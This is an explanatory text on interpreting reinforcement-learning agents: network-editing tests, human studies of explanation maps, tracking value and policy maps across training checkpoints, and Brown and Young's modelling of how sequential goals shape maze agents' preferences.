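A map over states can't by itself explain why an arrow points the way it does, because the map is made by moving the agent to new positions. Atrey and colleagues use this kind of move as an example of a change that alters more than the researcher intended. Moving the agent one square along a corridor changes its distance to the cheese, its distance to the corner and the walls around it, all at once. The difference between two squares therefore can't show which of these the network responded to. To find out, a researcher has to keep the agent in place and change one thing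 at a time, as Naderi and colleagues did when they edited single items in Crafter and decided in advance how the critic should rank the results.

Their three-part wording also works for policy maps. "The agent likes cheese" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that the arrows turn towards cheese when it is close, that the network has learned to respond to straight-line distance, and that the agent will therefore choose the cheese more often when a maze is redrawn to bring the cheese closer in a straight line without shortening the walk to it. If it does not, the explanation is wrong.

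### Testing an explanation by editing the network

An explanation may also be about what a particular part of the network does. Mini and colleagues tested such an explanation by swapping channels between mazes. In 2020, researchers working on CoinRun tested theirs by permanently changing the network's weights.

They had first estimated how much each object on the screen raised or lowered the critic's output. Coins generally raised it, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it. They traced these effects to features in one layer, each a particular combination of channels. If one feature really detects buzzsaws, then removing it should make the agent hit more buzzsaws without damaging its other skills. They altered the next layer so that it ignored the feature, then ran the agent on 10,000 levels. They did the same with a feature for enemies moving left. The table shows the percentage of levels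 the agent lost to each hazard:

| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

Each edit mainly affected the intended hazard. Enemies can change direction, which may be why the second edit also led to more collisions with enemies moving right. The researchers found the features by studying the critic, but the test measured the actor's mistakes. The test could work because the actor and critic share most of the network.

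After the edit, the agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them. Removing the feature increased these losses by only about 39% as much, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

An explanation that passes this kind of test may still hold only in familiar levels. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) applied the same tools to levels with the coin in unusual places, where the coin generally no longer raised the critic's output. But a commenter pointed out that these levels came from a slightly different version of the game than the one used in training, so moving the coin may not fully explain the change.

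An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 2026, researchers studied an agent trained on Heist, a maze game in which it must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. They built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put one of the four objects in each arm. The agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent the agent to the green key first 94% of the time. Activations in that layer are strongly negative at the start of a game and rise towards zero as the agent collects the keys, so the researchers thought that adding to them imitated a later stage, when the green key would be next. But subtracting 5.8 sent the agent to the red key 52% of the time, which this explanation doesn't predict, and the researchers were unsure of the cause.

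In another experiment, the researchers set one position in one channel to a chosen value and checked whether the agent went there. Many of these edits worked, but most of the successful values were far above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Edits that large show that the channel can be used to steer the agent, but not that it determines where the agent goes in normal play, because ordinary games wouldn't produce such high values.

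The best evidence came from setting activations to zero, which is within their normal range. When this was done throughout three of the four arms, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. It also avoided the zeroed arms when the researchers moved the keys around, which suggests that these activations mark places to visit rather than particular keys. This edit may still create an unusual combination of normal values, since the activations in three arms would rarely all be zero at the start of a game.

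Redrawing the policy map after an edit makes the test stricter. If a feature represents nearby cheese, removing the feature should change the arrows near the cheese but not the distant ones. An edit that changes arrows all over the maze may have redirected the agent by disrupting something else.

### Can people read the pictures correctly?

An accurate picture is of little use if readers draw the wrong conclusions from it. Researchers can test whether readers do this by showing them pictures of agents whose priorities the researchers already know.

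Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, showed people short clips of agents playing Pacman and asked them to compare the agents and describe their strategies. Participants who saw moments in which the choice of move mattered a lot did significantly better than those who saw moments that were simply common. Adding saliency maps to the clips made no significant difference in most cases.

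A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), replaced the saliency maps with *reward decomposition*, which trains a network to output a separate Q-value for each kind of reward. A driving agent might have separate Q-values for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane, and it chooses the action with the highest total. A bar chart of these values shows which reward contributes most to each choice.

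The researchers trained four driving agents and three Pacman agents with different priorities. They assigned each participant to one of four groups, which saw either important or randomly chosen moments, with or without the bar charts. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. After excluding people who rushed or failed an attention check, the researchers had 127 participants in the driving study and 159 in the Pacman study.

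The bar charts significantly improved people's answers in both games. Showing important moments helped in Pacman when there were no charts, but not in the driving game. Overall, among people who saw charts, those shown important moments did no better than those shown random ones.

The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. One Pacman agent had only slightly higher Q-values for eating ghosts than for eating ordinary pills. The table shows how often participants judged these two agents correctly:

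| | Driving agent | Pacman agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| Important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with charts | 44% | 20% |
| Important moments with charts | 55% | 31% |

The margins of error are wide. In the driving game, for example, the ranges for the two groups with charts overlap. The Pacman question had three possible answers, and no group did better than the 33% or so expected from random guessing.

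Two aspects of the design make the charts' advantage harder to interpret. The groups with charts saw still images, while the others saw videos. And in Pacman, the researchers had decided what each agent preferred partly by looking at its Q-values, so the charts showed people some of the evidence used to set the correct answers.

The participants' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. People who saw charts did better than people who saw videos of important moments, but they were no more confident or satisfied. Asking readers whether a value map seems clear is therefore a weak test of the map. A better test would be to draw maps for several agents with known differences, remove the labels and count how often readers match each map to the right agent.

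## How do the maps change during training?

A map describes a network at one moment. If the training program saves checkpoints, a researcher can draw the same map from each one and see the order in which the agent learned things.

### Comparing checkpoints fairly

A researcher should query every checkpoint on the same states. If each checkpoint's map uses positions from its own games, the positions change along with the network, and a rise in average value may mean only that a better agent gets into better positions. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, avoided this problem by testing all of AlphaZero's checkpoints on positions from human games.

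In a small grid, the fixed set can include every square. *GFlowState* (2026) describes a tool for following the training of a type of generative model. One test used a 20-by-20 grid with a high-reward area near each corner. By checking all the grid points at each stage, an expert could quickly see which areas the model had discovered. Previously, finding this out meant loading checkpoints one after another and inspecting their samples.

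If a fixed set of states comes from a skilled agent's games, early checkpoints won't have encountered most of them. Their output for those states may therefore be close to arbitrary, as with Naderi and colleagues' early Crafter critics.

The maps also need a shared colour scale, or a general rise in value won't show.

One training run can't show which changes are typical. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random seeds, for a million steps each. In an opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black's main options on the third move are to advance the a-pawn or bring out the king's knight. The table shows the probability each finished network gave to these moves:

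| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance the a-pawn | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bring out the knight | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

There is no major difference between the two moves in chess theory. Someone with only one run would have found a strong preference that two of the other three runs contradicted.

Checkpoints can also be too far apart. AlphaZero adopted the king's pawn opening within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training. It also took up a particular second move for White and dropped it almost as quickly. With a checkpoint every 100,000 steps, a researcher could easily miss that brief change.

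### How value spreads backwards

Suppose the critic's values for the corridor all start at 0 and the program updates them in sweeps. Each sweep applies the Bellman equation to every cell, using the values from the previous sweep.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Always right, sweep 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Always right, sweep 3 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
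| Always right, sweep 4 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Coin flip, sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Coin flip, sweep 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 5 |
| Coin flip, sweep 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 2.25 | 6.01 |
| Coin flip, sweep 4 | 0.46 | 1.01 | 3.16 | 6.01 |
| Coin flip, final | 2.75 | 3.36 | 4.72 | 7.12 |

Value spreads back from the prize by one cell per sweep. After two sweeps, cell 2 is blank on both maps only because the prize has not yet affected its estimate. The always-right agent's map is finished after four sweeps. The coin-flipping agent's values also reach cell 1 on the fourth sweep, but they keep rising for many more sweeps because that agent can move back and forth.

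*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) calls the edge of the coloured region the "value front" and measures the distance from the start to the nearest square whose highest Q-value is no longer zero. In the corridor, with the start in cell 1, this distance falls from 4 to 0 over four sweeps. In the paper's grid, it begins at 40. The paper plots the distance against completed games instead of training steps, which separates how far value spreads per game from how quickly the agent finishes each one.

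How far the front moves in each game depends on how the program trains the critic. If the agent walks from cell 1 to the prize and the program updates each cell as the agent leaves it, the front moves back one cell per game. If the program trains the critic on the full return, one game affects all four cells. PPO usually mixes real rewards with the critic's estimates, so value can spread several cells at once. A neural network also blurs the front, because an update for one cell affects others.

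Even a finished map is correct only for the agent's policy at that point in training, so an early map may describe an agent that still moves almost at random.

The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the pattern in the value map comes entirely from the policy. An agent on a five-by-five grid loses 1 point when it bumps into the edge and never earns any. If it moves at random, the squares furthest from the edge have the highest values. If it moves right more often than left, the highest values shift to the left, away from the edge it hits most. An agent that had learned to avoid the edge would lose nothing, so its correct value map would show zero on every square.

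When a square gets brighter between checkpoints, either the agent has improved or the critic has corrected an earlier underestimate of what the agent could already do. To find out which, a researcher can play games from that square with both checkpoints. If the average return hasn't changed, the second explanation is right.

### Policies that change in jumps

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, drew Mini and colleagues' arrow maps at successive checkpoints. Their agent is a mouse on an open 11-by-11 grid with cheese on one square. In a chosen share of training games the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. With a share of 40% and gamma at 0.98, a typical agent went through these stages:

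1. It moved up or left with probability 0.5 each, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner, but passed through the cheese if the cheese lay on a shortest route there.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The agent's return stayed roughly level during each stage and rose sharply between stages. If training had stopped during the second stage, the map would have shown an agent that collects cheese only on its way to the corner. A reader could mistake this for a settled preference, but further training removed it.

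Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 networks for each of 12 combinations of settings to check how regular the stages were. The first stage always came early. When 30% or 40% of games were corner games and gamma was 0.99, the agents always skipped the second stage and went straight to the third.

The network can also change while the map stays the same. The researchers estimated the complexity of each network's solution from how its performance responds to small changes in its weights. Across 25 networks, the estimate averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Within the third stage, the estimate gradually fell, although the policy hardly changed.

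Visitation heatmaps can also reveal stages of training. In *HASARD*, Tomilin and colleagues found random, risky, cautious and refined stages in an agent that collected health items and had to avoid poison. The training method continually adjusts the balance between reward and safety, so the switch from risky to cautious play may partly reflect a change in the training objective.

A blank area at the cautious stage doesn't show whether the agent would still behave riskily there, but a policy map of the same squares would.

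### What Atari and chess agents learned first

Early studies of Atari agents used saliency maps to track changes during training. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues made maps for checkpoints saved ten million frames apart, using frames from games played by fully trained agents. In Breakout, the maps were unfocused at first. Later, the actor's map centred on the ball and paddle, while the critic's brightened at the upper left of the brick wall, where the agent dug its tunnel. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming, and their maps were bright around the shield in front of the ship. Later agents aimed at particular enemies.

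Greydanus and colleagues suggested that the Breakout agent was learning the value of tunnelling. This is plausible, but later tests by Atrey and colleagues suggest that brightness around a tunnel on the map is weak evidence for it.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, quantified a similar comparison across six training runs. Their method gives each pixel in the frame a share of the network's output, so that the shares add up to the output. They then divided the average share of an object's pixels by the average for the whole frame, so a result of 2 would mean that the object's pixels had twice the average share. The ball became relevant first, then the paddle as the agent learned to hit the ball, and finally the corners where the agent dug tunnels.

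Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five kinds of agent on ten CoinRun levels and drew saliency maps at five checkpoints between 0 and 995,000 steps. One agent earned a bonus for reaching situations it couldn't predict, and its maps gradually focused on platform edges and items to collect. A DQN agent's maps stayed broad and inconsistent.

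The DQN agent's rewards also stayed low throughout, so its maps may show what an agent looks like when it has learned little rather than how DQN agents differ from others. Comparing agents with equal scores would help separate these explanations. The study is small and reports no repeats with other seeds.

Chess has no floor plan on which to draw values, so McGrath and colleagues summarised AlphaZero's value function with a formula. At each checkpoint, they fitted a weighted sum of the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens to the network's values for 100,000 positions. The weights show how much each type of piece contributes. By 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the standard piece values in chess books.

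The researchers then used broader concepts from the chess program Stockfish. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, began to influence the value at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000 steps. A good fit doesn't prove that the network uses these concepts, because the network might use something that usually occurs with them.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, compared versions of AlphaZero from their games before seeing the other results. He judged that the version trained for 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material and that the 32,000-step version had a solid one. He thought the 64,000-step version's main advantage was in king safety.

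AlphaZero's confidence in its first move also rose during training. At first it gave all 20 legal moves about the same probability, an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy was between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three runs. On Sequeira and Gervasio's scale, confidence rose from −1 to between −0.40 and −0.28. Confidence stayed low partly because the training games included deliberate randomness.

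### Training on one goal after another

Each of these agents trained on a single task. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, investigated what remains of an agent's first goal after it trains on a second.

Brown and Young's agents move through random 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. An agent gains 1 point for reaching the object, which ends the game, and loses 0.1 points for every other step. The object is a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, and is black, red or blue. Brown and Young used PPO to train one agent on each of the 12 possible objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. They left out blue objects in this second stage because the network receives red and blue in equivalent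 ways. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

Each preference test put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 games with each pair.

An agent's choices might have been erratic, since training never asked it to choose between these objects. To find out, Brown and Young fitted *Elo scores*, the system used to rate chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent picks A over B is:

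P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives a probability of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Scores like these can't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest, holding out a different quarter each time until they had predicted every pair. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This average covers a larger set of about 298 agents, including others that trained with a worthless second object in the maze.

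The preferences are therefore fairly consistent, although the agent needn't contain a ranking of objects. A network that adds its responses to redness and to crosses would also produce consistent choices.

To compare features, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a colour or a shape. Among the 108 agents trained without a second object in the maze, they found these patterns:

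- **Shape usually outweighs colour.** An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained on a red diamond did the opposite, so the pattern has exceptions. Black, the colour of the walls, had the least influence.
- **Early goals persist.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it anything in the second stage.
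- **A shared feature blocks a new one.** After training on a red diamond, an agent that trained on a red cross came to value red more. It valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.
- **Order matters when the goals share a feature.** Crosses often scored much lower if they belonged to the second goal than if they belonged to the first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

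Their agents preferred shape, whereas the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment chose an object of the right colour over one of the right shape. Which feature an agent favours seems to depend on the specific colours and shapes, and on how the network processes the image.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict each agent's choices from its list of training goals. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works like this:

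1. Give the imaginary agent ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape, all with the same slightly negative starting value.
2. Use a table of weights, called the saliency matrix, to turn the hidden numbers into a value for each feature. The table controls how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another.
3. Add the values of an object's colour and shape to get the object's value, v.
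4. Calculate the probability p that the agent reaches the goal instead of giving up, which is e^v / (1 + e^v).
5. Adjust the hidden numbers in 100 small steps to increase p + τh(p). Here h is the entropy of the two outcomes, and τ sets how strongly the formula discourages certainty.
6. If there is a second goal, repeat steps 3 to 5 for it, starting from the numbers that the first goal left behind.
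7. Predict the agent's choice between any two objects. Each object's probability is proportional to e^v, and the probability of reaching neither is proportional to 1.

The procedure has 57 settings: the 55 entries in the table, τ and the starting value. Brown and Young adjusted these to match the observed choices. All the agents share these settings, so the predictions for two agents differ only because their training goals differ.

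If the simulation runs for long enough, the goal's value settles at 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, this is about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81% of the time. To simplify, suppose a goal's value stops at 1.4, all features start at 0, and colour and shape gain value equally fast. An agent that trains on a red cross then ends up with a value of 0.7 each for red and crosses.

Another agent trains on a red diamond first and learns a value of 0.7 for red and 0.7 for diamonds. When it starts training on the red cross, that object is already worth 0.7 because it is red. The remaining 0.7 is split equally between red and cross, which gain 0.35 each.

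| Training goals | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The simplified model reproduces several observed patterns. Diamonds keep their value in the second row because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Red gains value in both stages, which leaves less for the cross to gain. Reversing the order swaps the values of crosses and diamonds.

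In the fitted model, the relative rates at which features gain value are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plus signs, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Diamonds gain value more slowly than red or blue, which is consistent with the agent that trained on a red diamond mostly learning to prefer red.

Brown and Young compared the full model with simpler versions. The table shows how often each model identified the object that the agent chose more often, again leaving out near-ties. The first column uses the full results, and the second leaves out games in which the agent reached neither object.

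| Model | All outcomes | Only games that reached an object |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| No effect of one feature on another | 84.16% | 75.26% |
| Uses only the last goal | 77.28% | 71.69% |

Leaving out the first goal makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the goals hardly affects them. Half of the 96 two-stage agents had goals with no feature in common, and order had no strong effect on those agents anyway. Brown and Young add that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

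These accuracies come from the data used to fit the model's settings. To test the model on new cases, they measured the mismatch between predicted and observed probabilities, where lower is better. The mismatch was 0.151 on the fitted data and 0.153 on agents left out of the fitting, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. When they fitted the model only to agents with one goal, its mismatch on agents with two goals was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that uses only the last goal. The model therefore seems to describe something general about how these agents learn, at least for one type of network, one training method and one kind of maze.

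### Equal scores, different preferences

In the simplified model, the agent trained only on the red cross and the agent trained on the red diamond first both give the red cross a value of 1.4. They would reach it equally often, so they would score the same in the final training mazes. Policy maps of those mazes might look the same too.

Now put both agents in a maze with a blue cross and a blue diamond, where blue is worth nothing to either:

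| | Reaches the cross | Reaches the diamond | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 32% | 45% | 23% |

The agents have opposite preferences, but no map of a maze containing only a red cross would show this, and the training curve may not either. In Brown and Young's experiments, the reward often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered. In some cases it didn't drop at all, because the agent was already drawn to a feature of the new goal.

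*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests for hidden differences of this kind by scoring agents on two sets of levels. The first set, which has 256 levels, doesn't distinguish the intended goal from its rival, but the second does. On the second set, the researchers also calculate how much reward the agent would have received if the rival goal had been the rewarded one. Some agents did well on the first set but pursued the rival goal on the second.

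A researcher who knows an agent's training history can use it to choose test objects. For an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, the useful mazes pair the features that the two goals don't share. If the history is unknown, as it may be for a downloaded network, the researcher has to test a much wider range of objects.

A difference between two finished agents doesn't show that their training histories caused it. AlphaZero's four runs ended with different favourite moves despite having the same history. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, although they argue that the many similar sequences partly make up for this, so their averages over many agents are better evidence than any single pair. To attribute one agent's preference for diamonds to its first goal, a researcher would need to train several agents on the same sequence and check that most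 of them develop the same preference.
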